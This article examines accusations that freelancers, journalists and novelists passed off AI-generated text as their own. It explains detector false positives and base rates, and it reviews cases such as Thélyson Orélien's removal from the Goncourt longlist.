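# Accusations of AI authorship against employees and writers, and the risk of accusing the innocent

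## What an accusation of AI authorship is and what it rests on

An accusation of AI authorship is a claim that someone has passed off as their own work text from a language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text in answer to a prompt. Such accusations became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Many of the early ones came from teachers accusing students. Since then, clients have accused freelance copywriters, and readers have accused novelists, journalists and prize-winners. Some of the accused then lost work, contracts or a place on a prize list. Often the accuser has run the text through a detector, software that judges from the finished text alone whether a language model wrote it. A detector's verdict that all or part of a text is AI-generated is called a flag.

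### What the accused is supposed to have done

A person who says that a novelist "used AI" may mean that a model wrote the novel, that a model edited it, that the novelist broke a rule or a contract, or that the novelist lied about using AI. People often confuse these accusations, although one can be true while another is false.

Even the line between writing and editing is hard to draw. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a mathematical essay on detection, describes one writer who asks a model only to correct the grammar, another who takes an outline from the model but writes every sentence, and a third who supplies an argument, gets back a draft and rebuilds it paragraph by paragraph. Calling all three texts "AI-written" would be odd, and calling none of them that would be nearly as odd. Text that a model wrote is usually called AI-generated, text by a person who used a model to research,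 edit or translate is called AI-assisted, and text that contains passages of both kinds is called mixed. But "AI-generated" could still mean that some of the model's words survive in the final version, that most of the words are the model's, or that the model wrote the first draft, and a text can meet one of these definitions and fail the others.

Schnell's essay is itself a hard case. GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, wrote parts of the early drafts. Schnell then rewrote most sections, checked the literature and published an account of who had done what. The essay would break the rules of a journal that forbids generated drafts, but not those of a journal that requires only disclosure.

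Whether a writer broke a rule by using AI depends on what the rule says, and often no clear rule exists. The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, points out that journalism's older ethical codes offer little guidance on AI drafting when the result is accurate and original. A third of the people it surveyed in six countries said they were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article.

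An accusation of lying about AI use is separate from an accusation of using it. On 21 October 2026 the Quebec publisher Boréal cut ties with the novelist Thélyson Orélien. La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) reports Boréal's complaints that AI had played a part in the writing of *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die") and that Orélien had repeatedly assured the house that it had not. Orélien has denied using AI for the novel. If Boréal is right, the complaint about his assurances would hold even if AI had contributed very little.

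The charges can also apply to different people, since someone other than the named author may have used the AI. Readers accused Mia Ballard of using AI to write the horror novel *Shy Girl*, and the publisher Hachette dropped the book in March 2026. According to The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*, Ballard replied that she had not "personally" used AI, but that an acquaintance she had hired to edit an earlier, self-published version had.

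The complaint against Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about AI, concerned accuracy. The book contained invented quotations, which are a fault whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Northeastern University reports that Rosenbaum then said he had used ChatGPT and Claude in the research, writing and editing, and that he took responsibility for the errors.

### Three kinds of evidence

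A reader's impression can show that a text resembles typical language model output. A detector score can show such a resemblance by one program's measure. Process evidence, meaning records of how a text was written, such as drafts, version history, notes, messages and file metadata, can show what somebody did, at least for the steps that left a record.

Schnell sets out the steps that lead from a statistical resemblance to a claim about the text's source, then to a claim about what a particular person did, and finally to a claim that the person broke the rules. No step follows from the one before by logic alone. A detector's score is evidence about the resemblance and perhaps about the source. To show what the person did, an accuser needs something like an admission, a witness or a record. To show that the person broke a rule, the accuser also needs the rule itself.

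A reader's suspicion and a high score from an AI detector are not fully independent evidence of AI authorship. The Reuters Institute notes that detectors pick up much the same features that suspicious readers complain of, such as certain sentence structures and word choices. A person whose natural style has those features will both raise a reader's suspicion and get a high score.

Process evidence is better, but it can also be misleading or ambiguous. Gaviola (2026), in *Proving Humanity*, a piece for the writers' organisation Authors Alliance, observes that a writer can keep a model's answer open in one tab and type it out by hand in another, which would leave an innocent-looking typing record. An incriminating record can be just as hard to interpret. Fabris (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*, reports that Boréal's case against Orélien rests on traces of AI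 in the metadata of the novel's working files. Such traces are firmer evidence than a score, but Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, cautions that they do not yet reveal exactly what the AI did. A request for a synonym might leave traces, just as a request for a chapter might.

### The four numbers behind a flag

Suppose an editor runs a detector on 100 texts, 20 written by a model and 80 by people, and gets the results below. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

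| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Human-written | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The 4 human-written texts that the detector flagged are false positives. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 4 out of 80, or 5 per cent. The detection rate is the share of AI-generated texts that it flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent. The base rate is the share of all texts checked that are AI-generated, here 20 out of 100, or 20 per cent.

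In the table, 4 of the 22 flagged texts are human-written, so 18 per cent of the flagged writers are innocent, not the 5 per cent that the false positive rate might suggest. That 18 per cent would change with the base rate even if the detector stayed the same.

To fill in such a table, a tester must know where every text came from. One way is to use old texts. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier, through five detectors. An editor with a suspicious manuscript doesn't know where it came from, and so can't tell which row of the table it belongs to.

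### Corroborated, disputed, refuted

Since the truth is often out of reach, it is more useful to sort cases by the state of the evidence.

An accusation is corroborated when an admission, or evidence other than style and detector scores, supports it. Rosenbaum's statement corroborates the charge that AI played a part in his book. An accusation is disputed when the accused denies it and nothing has settled the matter. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who sent a writing sample to a prospective client and was told that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote all of it herself and believes she lost the job because of the flags. The client told NPR that the choice was based on experience and fit.

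A document's history or date can refute an accusation of AI authorship. In 2023 a professor at the University of California, Davis, reported a student for cheating after several detectors flagged the student's work. Gaviola recounts that the accusation failed after the student produced the document's history and testified. NPR describes how the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector reported 98.7 per cent confidence that a machine had written one of them. Nobody had accused Shane, but the flag was plainly false because the book came out three years before ChatGPT.

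It takes more than a denial to refute an accusation, and more than a high score to corroborate one. Each label applies to a specific charge, so one person's case can have two. If Boréal has described the metadata correctly, they corroborate the charge that Orélien's novel involved some AI, but the much larger claim that AI wrote nearly all of it remains in dispute. Ballard's own statement likewise supports the charge that AI was used on *Shy Girl*, but she disputes the charge that she used it herself.

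### Why published cases yield no error rate

Nobody can work out how often accusers are wrong by counting the false accusations among the known ones, for two reasons.

Most cases stay disputed because outsiders have only the finished text. Schnell argues from probability that if a person could have written a text, however unlikely that is, and a model could have too, the words alone cannot establish with certainty which of them did. Only a text that no human could have written would be certain to come from a model, and ordinary prose is never like that. A longer text may give better and even strong evidence, but not proof. The publishing commentator Jane Friedman also holds that nobody can definitively prove AI use from a work itself. The Reuters Institute concludes that an editor with doubts about a reporter will usually be unable to know for sure, even after comparing old articles, talking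 to the reporter and asking for a document history.

The other reason is that the cases reported in the press are unrepresentative. A writer who did use a model and got caught has good reason not to protest publicly. Innocent writers sometimes have reason to stay quiet too. McGraw chose not to press the point with the client because the job was minor, and some freelancers have signed non-disclosure agreements. Editors who suspect a submission may decline it without giving a reason, so the writer never learns of the suspicion. The public mostly hears protests from people who felt wronged and scandals about books that were already selling. Nobody knows how many other accusations there are or how many of those were right.

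### A short chronology

Detectors appeared soon after ChatGPT. Edward Tian, a student at Princeton, created GPTZero in January 2023, and OpenAI released its own detector on 31 January. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, in the company's tests on a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the detector flagged 26 per cent of the AI-generated texts and 9 per cent of the human-written ones. At those rates, it would flag about five of the AI-generated texts and seven of the human-written ones among the hundred in the table above. OpenAI warned users not to base decisions mainly on the tool, and withdrew it on 20 July because of its low accuracy.

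Editors had reason to worry. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 the number had doubled, and the magazine temporarily closed to submissions.

During 2023 and 2024, the accusations spread to paid work. *AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway*, Germain's June 2024 report for Gizmodo, draws on interviews with copywriters who had lost clients or platform accounts after detectors flagged their articles. Authory, which sells services to writers and so has an interest in the subject, published a similar account from a freelancer under the pseudonym Michael Berben.

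The big publishing cases came in 2026. Hachette dropped *Shy Girl* in March. In May the New York Times reported the false quotations in Rosenbaum's book. That same month, readers pointed out that a winning story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize had scored 100 per cent on Pangram, a widely used AI detector, but the organisers stood by the story. The Académie Goncourt, which awards France's best-known literary prize, removed Orélien's novel from its longlist in September, and Boréal broke with him in October.

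### From suspicion to sanction

An accusation usually begins with a reader who thinks the prose seems off, pastes a passage into a detector, gets a percentage and tells somebody. It may then pass through many people before it reaches someone with the power to punish. For *Shy Girl*, Friedman traces the evidence from ordinary readers to the publishing consultant Thad McIlroy and then to the New York Times, which took it to Hachette. Hachette cancelled the book one day later, after what the company called a thorough review, according to The Washington Times (2026). Readers had voiced doubts well before that, and Friedman cannot explain why Hachette waited for the newspaper.

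The Goncourt case moved faster, with only four days between an anonymous account accusing Orélien and the novel being removed, according to Garatynski (2026) in *La littérature de franchise et son made-by*. By then the Academy could cite "several credible researchers and journalists" who thought the book was very largely AI-generated, although Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations* that different detectors gave different results. Orélien called the campaign racially motivated and promised a file that would prove his authorship, but the Academy did not wait for it.

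Some editors who suspect AI use stop short of an accusation. Friedman knows of publishers who use a detector's result only to open a conversation with the author. Neil Clarke, who edits *Clarkesworld*, thinks an editor should reject a doubtful submission and keep the suspicion private. This protects the writer's reputation but gives the writer no chance to respond to the suspicion.

For freelancers, the whole process from accusation to decision can take just a couple of emails, because the client who runs the detector also makes the decision. Kimberly Gasuras, a reporter in Ohio who says she does not use AI, told Germain that the writing platform WritersAccess warned her once after a detector flagged her work. She wrote back to defend herself and heard nothing. A few months later, the platform suspended her account.

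## Employees, freelancers and newspaper contributors accused of using AI

### Copywriters in 2023 and 2024

The first detailed accounts of lost work came from freelance copywriters, who write blog posts and web pages for businesses. Michael Berben had been freelancing for three years and had written about 200 articles when his main client started using an AI detector. It rated his latest articles 95 per cent likely to be AI-generated. The client then checked his earlier work and got scores between 65 and 95 per cent, although Berben had written many of those articles before ChatGPT was widely available. Authory's account names neither the client nor the detector. It probably dates from 2023, since it mentions OpenAI's withdrawal of its own detector that July.

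The client ended the contract immediately, and Berben lost most of his income. He gave the client access to his full Google Docs edit history, but it didn't change its mind. He also wrote to the company behind the detector, which told him to open an account, buy credits and test the articles himself.

The scores for the older articles should have made the client doubt the detector. If it flagged work that Berben could hardly have produced with ChatGPT, it may have been reacting to his style, in which case its flags on his recent work meant little. Authory goes much further and calls false positives "the norm", but one man's case can't show that.

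Ohio reporter Kimberly Gasuras ran into trouble with WritersAccess in 2023, when some of the platform's clients were already replacing writers with ChatGPT. The platform had checked her work with Originality.AI, a paid detector. After the first warning, she began running her articles through other detectors before submitting them, but WritersAccess still suspended her account, citing "excessive use of AI". She told Germain that she had been a news reporter for 24 years and had no need of AI. Her experience shows that she could write the articles herself, but it doesn't show that she did. WritersAccess did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment, so its side of the case and the detector scores are missing.

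Another Ohio copywriter, whom Germain calls Mark, had worked with a client for three years when he learned by email that his latest article had been rated 95 per cent likely to be AI-generated. He sent the client the Google Doc in which he had drafted the article, with its timestamps, but the client was not persuaded. Mark said that he lost 90 per cent of his income and took a maintenance job at a local store.

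Mark's and Berben's stories both involve three years of work, a score of 95 per cent, a rejected Google Docs history and the loss of most of an income. Both names are pseudonyms and the accounts could describe the same man, so it would be unwise to count them as independent cases. Either way, the accusation is still disputed, because neither account mentions anyone other than the client examining the files.

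A publication accused Michael Michelsen, a freelance business and technology writer in California, of using AI, which he says he has never done. He read that he could defend himself by showing the editor his work in progress, but he had nothing useful to show because his notes are usually illegible, sometimes even to him. He then ran his article through a detector called JustDone, which attributed 77.8 per cent of it to AI. The same detector attributed 80 per cent of Shakespeare's *Twelfth Night* to AI. That result is a good reason to distrust JustDone, but it doesn't show whether the publication had good grounds for its suspicion.

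### The reply from Originality.AI

Jonathan Gillham, the chief executive of Originality.AI, told Germain that his company hears such stories more often than it would like and understands the pain that false positives cause. He also argued that detectors protect honest writers, because without detectors they would have to compete with people who paste in text from ChatGPT, and pay would fall.

Gillham also made a commercial argument. Companies had told him that Google had removed their entire sites from its search index, and that they hadn't known their writers were using AI. Berben's client similarly feared that Google would rank AI-generated pages lower. A Google spokesperson told Germain that this misreads the policy. The spokesperson said Google acts against low-value pages produced in bulk to manipulate search results, however they are made, and doesn't penalise a site simply for containing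 some AI-generated text. If that is accurate, some copywriters lost clients over a much smaller danger than the clients believed.

Gillham recommended against using the tool to punish students, because a student hands in only a few essays a year, whereas a professional writer produces so much that the detector has more chances to get it right. That reasoning holds if the detector's mistakes are random and the client looks at the overall pattern. But a detector that reacts to someone's natural style will make the same mistake repeatedly, as may have happened with Berben's back catalogue.

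Writers who submit many articles are also at greater risk if a client acts on a single flag. Originality.AI reported a false positive rate of 2.8 per cent at the time. At that rate, and if errors were independent, an honest writer who submitted 100 articles would have about a 94 per cent chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

Some clients also misunderstood the scores. Germain ran one of his own articles through Originality.AI and got "70% Original" and "30% AI". The scores meant 70 per cent confidence that a person had written the article, but they look as if they mean that a chatbot wrote 30 per cent of it. Several writers told him they had had to argue with clients over this.

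Others said they had lost work on platforms that required them to use Grammarly, a program that corrects spelling and grammar and suggests rewordings. Writers and detection companies say its corrections can cause detectors to flag text as AI-written. If so, the platforms penalized writers for using a program they were required to use. Grammarly's head of education disputes that the ordinary suggestions have this effect, but agrees that detectors should flag text from the program's generative features.

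### Contributors who deny the charge

By 2026 the accuser was often a stranger using an AI detector, and the accusation was public from the start. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) describes people who use Pangram, the detector that also figured in the Commonwealth prize dispute, to search publications for AI-generated prose.

Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist and frequent opinion writer, published an essay in the New York Times on 25 November 2026 that argued against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers soon posted screenshots in which Pangram classified more than 70 per cent of the essay as AI-generated. This figure estimates how much of the text came from a model, whereas Mark's 95 per cent was a likelihood. Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, repeated the test with the same result. She then tested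 several of Alpert's other articles from 2026, which scored more than 90 per cent, with a handful at 100.

Alpert says he used no AI on the essay or any of the others. When Dupré asked whether AI had generated or edited any text in the final version, Alpert replied that he wrote the article himself and occasionally accepts automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. He pointed out that the essay went through several rounds of revision with Times editors, and he suspects some of the criticism is political.

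Dupré also tested articles that Alpert wrote in the 2010s, including a Times essay from 2012, and Pangram classified them as entirely human-written. This counts against him more than the single score does, because if Pangram were merely mistaking his natural style for a model's, it should have flagged the older articles too. Alpert says that his writing has changed a great deal and that many editors have shaped it over two decades. That could explain some of the difference, but nobody has shown whether it could explain all of it. The comparison also relies on one program, and no draft, file or admission supports it.

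The Times has the draft that Alpert submitted, which is better evidence than Pangram's result. The draft would show which of the flagged sentences were his and which came from the editors, though not how he wrote his own. The newspaper did not respond to Dupré. Her report of 1 December mentions no sanction, and the accusation remains disputed.

Even with a full account of how a piece was drafted, people might disagree about whether the writer broke the Times's rule on AI. Since May 2026 the Times has forbidden contributors to use generative AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. Some grammar checkers now include generative features, so a writer who accepts a suggested correction could break the rule without thinking of it as using AI.

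An earlier dispute concerned a personal essay by Kate Gilgan, published in the Times's "Modern Love" column in November 2025. Becky Tuch of Lit Mag News wrote on X that it read exactly like "AI slop", though Futurism noted at the time that nothing was proven. Futurism later reported that Gilgan had told The Atlantic she had not copied and pasted language from a model. But she told Dupré in *We Talked to a Writer Accused of Publishing An AI-Generated Essay* that she had asked an AI to draw on everything it could find online to help her get the essay into the Times. Her statements support the charge that AI helped with the essay, but not that it wrote the sentences, which is what most readers would take "AI slop" to mean.

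*AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, a study led by computer scientists at the University of Maryland, identified three Wall Street Journal opinion articles as AI-generated. The researchers used Pangram's technology to look for AI-generated text in American newspapers. They estimated that more than 9 per cent of the news contained at least some, with much higher rates at small local papers.

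James Taranto of the Journal ran the three articles through Pangram's public website, and Requarth quotes the results in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*. Pangram rated an article by a contributor named Blum as 100 per cent human and one by a contributor named Spencer as 44 per cent AI. Only the third was still rated as fully AI-generated. Taranto then found another set of labels in the researchers' own database, which listed Spencer's article as AI and the other two as mixed. Spencer told him that he doesn't use AI at all, though he circulates drafts among friends. Blum said that he uses ChatGPT to check grammar.

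Three articles are too few to discredit every accusation based on Pangram, though Taranto, who was defending his own newspaper's pages, thought these inconsistencies were enough. The tool may have changed between the two tests, and its first result could have been right. But the episode shows that a writer's label can depend on when and how somebody ran the test, which makes it a poor basis for naming people in a research paper.

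The AI-written articles that accusers look for are fairly uncommon at the big papers. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Semafor checked 310 guest articles published over one month in the Times, the Journal and the Washington Post. Pangram labelled ten of them, about 3 per cent, as at least 80 per cent AI, and found some AI-generated text in another 40.

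### Contributors who admitted it

Some accused contributors did not deny using AI. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI scandals kept by the British trade publication Press Gazette, includes four opinion writers whose use of AI is undisputed, although there is sometimes disagreement about how much they used it.

| Writer and outlet | What AI did, by the writer's or outlet's account | What the outlet did |
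|---|---|---|
| Jo Tarnawsky, Crikey, March 2026 | Proofread, checked the sense, suggested subheadings and some phrasing | Removed the article and three earlier ones |
| Cath Ellis, Sydney Morning Herald, June 2026 | Turned her notes and earlier work into the basis for early drafts | Removed the article |
| Ricardo Hausmann, Financial Times, August 2026 | Condensed a longer draft | Kept the article, with a note that AI use had broken the rules |
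| Stanley Druckenmiller, Wall Street Journal, August 2026 | Helped to write it, but did not write "the whole thing" | Kept the article and defended it |

Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister, described the lightest AI use of these writers but lost the most articles. She came under suspicion when the AI professor Toby Walsh wrote on LinkedIn that AI had written much of her article. She admitted to much less than that. Even the use she admitted broke the rules of Crikey, an Australian news site that forbids any AI use, but its editor-in-chief conceded that Crikey should have sent her the guidelines beforehand.

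Ellis, a professor who studies academic integrity, insisted that she had written her article "with" AI, which she said was very different from its being written "by" AI. Her university backed her, saying that she had uploaded 40,000 words of her own material to Microsoft's Copilot and that the resulting drafts reflected her own thinking. The Herald's executive editor replied that AI "cannot be used to write stories for publication", regardless of who had the ideas.

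In two of these cases, unusually, a detector's percentage can be compared with an account of how the writer worked. Pangram marked Hausmann's article as 79 per cent AI. According to the Financial Times, AI had shortened a longer draft, but readers could not tell from the score that this draft existed. Druckenmiller's article scored 100 per cent, though he says that he rejected some of the AI's suggestions and that it did not write everything. He may be understating the AI's part. But if both accounts are true, an article can get a very high score even when a person did a good deal of the work.

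Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor, criticised the US Treasury's purchases of its own bonds in a Wall Street Journal op-ed. He told the news site NOTUS that he now writes everything with AI, for the same reason that he uses a calculator for maths. Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's editorial page, said that what matters is whether an article reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it, and added that the Journal had known Druckenmiller for many years. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that the Journal added no disclosure for readers even after Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI, and that its newsroom and opinion pages follow different standards.

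### Journalists who lost their jobs or commissions

Journalists who depended on an outlet for work fared worse. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a supplement whose summer reading list included books that don't exist. Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who compiled the list, confirmed that AI had produced part of it. King Features, the syndicate that supplied the supplement, ended its relationship with him.

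The New York Times dropped the freelance reviewer Alex Preston in March 2026 after a reader noticed that his review of a novel resembled an earlier one in the Guardian. Kavanagh (2026), in *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review*, says that the overlap extended to full paragraphs. Preston said he had used an AI tool on his own draft and had failed to notice that it inserted the Guardian's language. He apologised to both papers. The Times said it had found no problems in his previous reviews.

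Tobitt also lists a salaried reporter, Benj Edwards, who covered AI as a senior reporter for Ars Technica, an American technology site. The site fired him after publishing invented quotations attributed to a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh. Edwards said that he had been ill and had tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from a post on Shambaugh's blog. When the tool refused to process the post, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. He denied having used AI to write the article. Ars Technica's editor-in-chief called the episode a serious failure of standards and said that a review of recent work had found nothing else.

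The Danish newspaper Berlingske suspended a journalist in May 2026 after an AI tool made up quotations from experts. The journalist had asked the tool to summarise the experts' quotations from an older article but had not given it the article. Mediahuis, a newspaper group, suspended Peter Vandermeersch, the former head of its Irish business, from a fellowship after one of its own papers found unverifiable quotations in 15 of his 53 blog posts. He admitted that he had relied on AI summaries. He also said he had realised late in 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations but had not corrected them at the time.

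All five cases began with a fault that anyone could check, such as a missing book, a copied paragraph or an invented quotation. Tobitt mentions no detector score in any of them. The faults and the admissions that followed make these accusations much better supported than those against the copywriters. But the cases are weak evidence of how editors punish AI use itself, because an editor might well dismiss a reporter for invented quotations even if no AI had been involved.

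Staff fared better when the fault was smaller or the rules were looser. In May 2026, the Times corrected an article in which a reporter had presented an AI-generated summary of a Canadian politician's views as a quotation. The paper's note said that the reporter should have checked, and Tobitt does not mention a dismissal. In July, *Marie Claire* Australia published an article that still contained a chatbot's comment on its own rewording. This was close to conclusive evidence of AI use, but the publisher said that the reporter had acted within company policy. It removed the article but did not dismiss the reporter.

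### Salaried staff outside the media

Few cases involving salaried employees outside the media are publicly documented. The best known is probably that of Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, who apparently wrote *Who Wrote This?*, the essay on detection. If so, he had a personal stake in its argument. The Dartmouth, the college's student newspaper, reported in *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) that Pangram flagged both his opinion pieces and some of his scholarly work. Schnell acknowledged using AI to make his writing more efficient but said it was no substitute for his own "intellectual judgment or authorship". No published account of the case indicates that he was disciplined.

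Such discipline may be more common than the few reports suggest. Employers have little reason to announce that they have warned or dismissed someone over a memo, and the employee is unlikely to want future employers to know. Newspaper cases are more visible because newspapers publish corrections and their rivals write about them. Employment tribunals, arbitrators and unions may have records of disputes that never reached the press.

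### Why freelancers are most exposed

A company that wants to dismiss an employee usually has to give a reason, and the employee may be able to challenge it through a grievance procedure, a union or a court. A client can drop a freelancer without a hearing or an appeal by no longer sending work, since it seldom owes the freelancer another commission. Even when the client gives a reason, as Mark's did, no one has to consider the freelancer's reply.

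The client also stands to lose more by keeping a writer who uses AI than by dropping one who doesn't. Suppose a client expects to lose $5,000 of business if Google demotes its site over a writer's AI-generated text, and finding another writer costs $100. With these invented figures, dropping the writer is cheaper once the client thinks the chance of AI use is above about 2 per cent. This calculation leaves out the freelancer's lost income. A client who reasons this way can drop a writer without believing they are guilty, and even good evidence of innocence may not bring the client's doubt below that threshold.

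That loss can be very large, because many freelancers get most of their income from one source. Berben and Mark each lost most of their income through a single decision. An opinion writer such as Hausmann, who has a chair at Harvard, still has a salary after losing an article.

Reputation also protects some people much better than others. Gigot cited the Journal's long relationship with Druckenmiller as a reason to trust an article that Druckenmiller admitted writing with AI. Mark had worked with his client for three years, denied using AI and produced a record of his drafting, but the client still let him go. Some of this difference is fair, because a newspaper wants Druckenmiller's opinion, while a client who hires a copywriter is paying for the writing itself and could have got ChatGPT's version for almost nothing. That explains why AI use would matter more in Mark's case, but not why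 his client needed so little evidence of it.

Newcomers are even worse off, because fraud has made editors distrust them. In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press removed a column after the name on the invoice didn't match the byline and the author turned out to be fictitious. Its opinion editor, who considers detectors unreliable, then pulled three more scheduled columns because he had noticed "similar signs". He may have been right about all three, but a real beginner who showed the same signs would also have lost the commission.

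In 2025, the editors of The Grind, a Toronto magazine, began to suspect, partly because of the style, that seven articles they had commissioned were written with AI. They asked the writers about their sources, and some sent fake phone numbers and addresses for people they claimed to have interviewed. An honest reporter could have passed this check in an afternoon. It would be less useful for clearing a copywriter accused over an article on gutter cleaning, because copywriters usually don't interview anyone for that kind of work.

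## Book deals and literary prizes lost after accusations

A publisher has more reason to want solid evidence before dropping a novelist than a client has before dropping a copywriter, because it has usually signed a contract, paid an advance and spent months promoting the book to booksellers. In 2026 the Quebec publisher Boréal took a month to decide what to do about Thélyson Orélien, while the Goncourt jury took four days. Neither established how much of his novel a language model had written, and nobody has established this for the year's other disputed works.

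### The accusation against Thélyson Orélien

*C'était ça ou mourir*, Orélien's first novel, is about a teacher who escapes from gang-controlled Haiti and travels through a dozen countries on the way to Canada. *In France, the Publishing Industry Endures an Autumn of Discontent* (Snaije, 2026) describes the book's rise from an unsolicited manuscript to a contender for at least five prestigious prizes. Publishers in more than 20 countries had bought translation rights. Grasset reportedly paid €300,000 for the French rights (Hürriyet Daily News).

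On 2 September the Académie Goncourt put the book on its first list of 16 novels. The winner receives only about ten euros, but the prize can raise a book's sales by hundreds of thousands of copies, according to *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (Murua, 2026).

On the afternoon of Monday 21 September, an anonymous X account with 92 followers asked whether people had heard of the novel, then said that AI had written almost all of it. The post included screenshots from Pangram, which put the AI share at "almost 100%". This description of the post comes from de Vignemont's *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* (2026), an opinion piece sharply critical of the accusers. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), a digest of French press coverage, names the account as "Balance ton Claude", roughly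 "Denounce your Claude".

The news agency AFP soon asked Samuel Fitoussi, a 29-year-old columnist for the conservative daily Le Figaro, whether he was behind the account. He repeatedly denied it. Three days later Le Figaro identified him, and he acknowledged working on the account with four other people, whom he did not name. Fitoussi told the press that the group wanted to defend human writing and was not motivated by Orélien's politics or the novel's subject. Critics suspect that Orélien's race and his sympathetic portrayal of migration were major motives.

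Anybody with a copy of the novel could repeat the Pangram test, so the accusation didn't depend on the group's word, which Fitoussi's false denials give good reason to distrust. The group's motives matter more in explaining why it tested this book and not others.

Max Spero, Pangram's creator, said the novel undoubtedly contained AI writing. He also said that the software's analysis is statistical and leaves some uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with his first claim. Léa Bory, a specialist in text analysis, suspected AI before she used any detector, pointing to repeated turns of phrase, a rhythm of threes and a very uniform style. Her suspicion adds only a little to the evidence from Pangram, since detectors react to similar features. Newsrooms that ran the novel through other detectors got conflicting results.

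Orélien called the accusations "slander and heresy" and told AFP, "I wrote this novel myself." *How AI allegations led Quebec author from prestigious awards* (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026) reports that he says he began the book in 2017 in Laval, north of Montreal. Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026), on the news page of a company that sells AI writing software, reports that he has also said he drafted it in 2019.

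No language model available in 2019 could write a coherent novel, so a draft from that year that closely matched the published book would have nearly refuted the charge. Orélien promised to produce a file of proof.

### The Goncourt decision

The Academy removed the novel on Friday 25 September, without waiting for the file. It said that the book was "in all likelihood" very largely the product of AI, and that it wanted to protect the integrity of the prize and promote literature written by men and women. A jury is free to act on a probability, since it owes no author a place on its list, but the Academy did not say how it had weighed the conflicting detector results.

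A month later the Academy's president, Philippe Claudel, gave a much firmer account. He said in a French radio interview that everything had pointed the same way, whichever detector was used. RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) takes its title from that interview. AFP and de Vignemont both report the opposite. Claudel's claim of unanimity is doubtful, though the Academy may have consulted tools that happened to agree while journalists tried others.

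Claudel also mentioned plagiarism. On 23 September, two days before the removal, the Montreal newspaper La Presse had reported that a 2013 column by Orélien was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of an article from The Philippine Star. Radio-Canada found phrases from a 1960 French book in a novella by Orélien that won an audience prize in 2010. Orélien later admitted copying passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026).

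Copying an article in 2013 makes the author's word on who wrote a text less credible, but it doesn't show that a model wrote a novel published in 2026. A jury that had to choose between a detector's result and his denial could reasonably consider the copying, though the Academy's statement about AI would then rest partly on evidence unrelated to AI.

Claudel said that the 15 other novels on the list also went through Pangram and passed easily, apart from "a few ridiculous dregs", which he did not attribute to particular books. If Pangram routinely mistook contemporary French fiction for a model's work, some of these novels should have scored high too, but something peculiar to Orélien's style could still have set the detector off. Claudel's remark also shows that the Academy was willing to overlook a small amount of flagged text, though not how much.

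Philippe Jaenada won the Goncourt on 3 November for *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*. The next day, Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026) reported that he had used AI for the book. According to Snaije, he had slipped in a sentence written by AI. In ATS's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026), he denies any large-scale use and describes what he did as limited and playful. His novel was presumably among the 15 that passed the scan. One AI-written sentence would hardly change the score of a whole book.

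Snaije describes the reaction to Jaenada as muted compared with the outrage over Orélien, and the difference has prompted complaints of a racial double standard. The alleged offences differ greatly in size, and Jaenada admitted his. Still, by his own account, an Academy that exists to honour human writing gave its prize to a book containing a machine-written sentence. Its objection to Orélien's novel must therefore have been to the amount of machine-written text, and the only estimates of that amount came from detectors.

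In September, the Salon du livre de l'Estrie, a Quebec book fair, withdrew Orélien's title of guest of honour and cancelled his two events. That month, a Strasbourg prize also suspended the novel's candidacy, and most other prizes dropped it from their lists. But at a festival in Manosque, in the south of France, an audience of several hundred applauded him.

### Boréal's investigation and the metadata

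Boréal at first supported its author. On the day of the Goncourt decision, it suspended promotion of the book, saying this was for Orélien's well-being. It said it could neither confirm nor deny the allegations and asked people not to jump to conclusions. Grasset declared its "absolute trust" in him. On 14 October, Boréal was still selling the novel and said it would continue to sell it.

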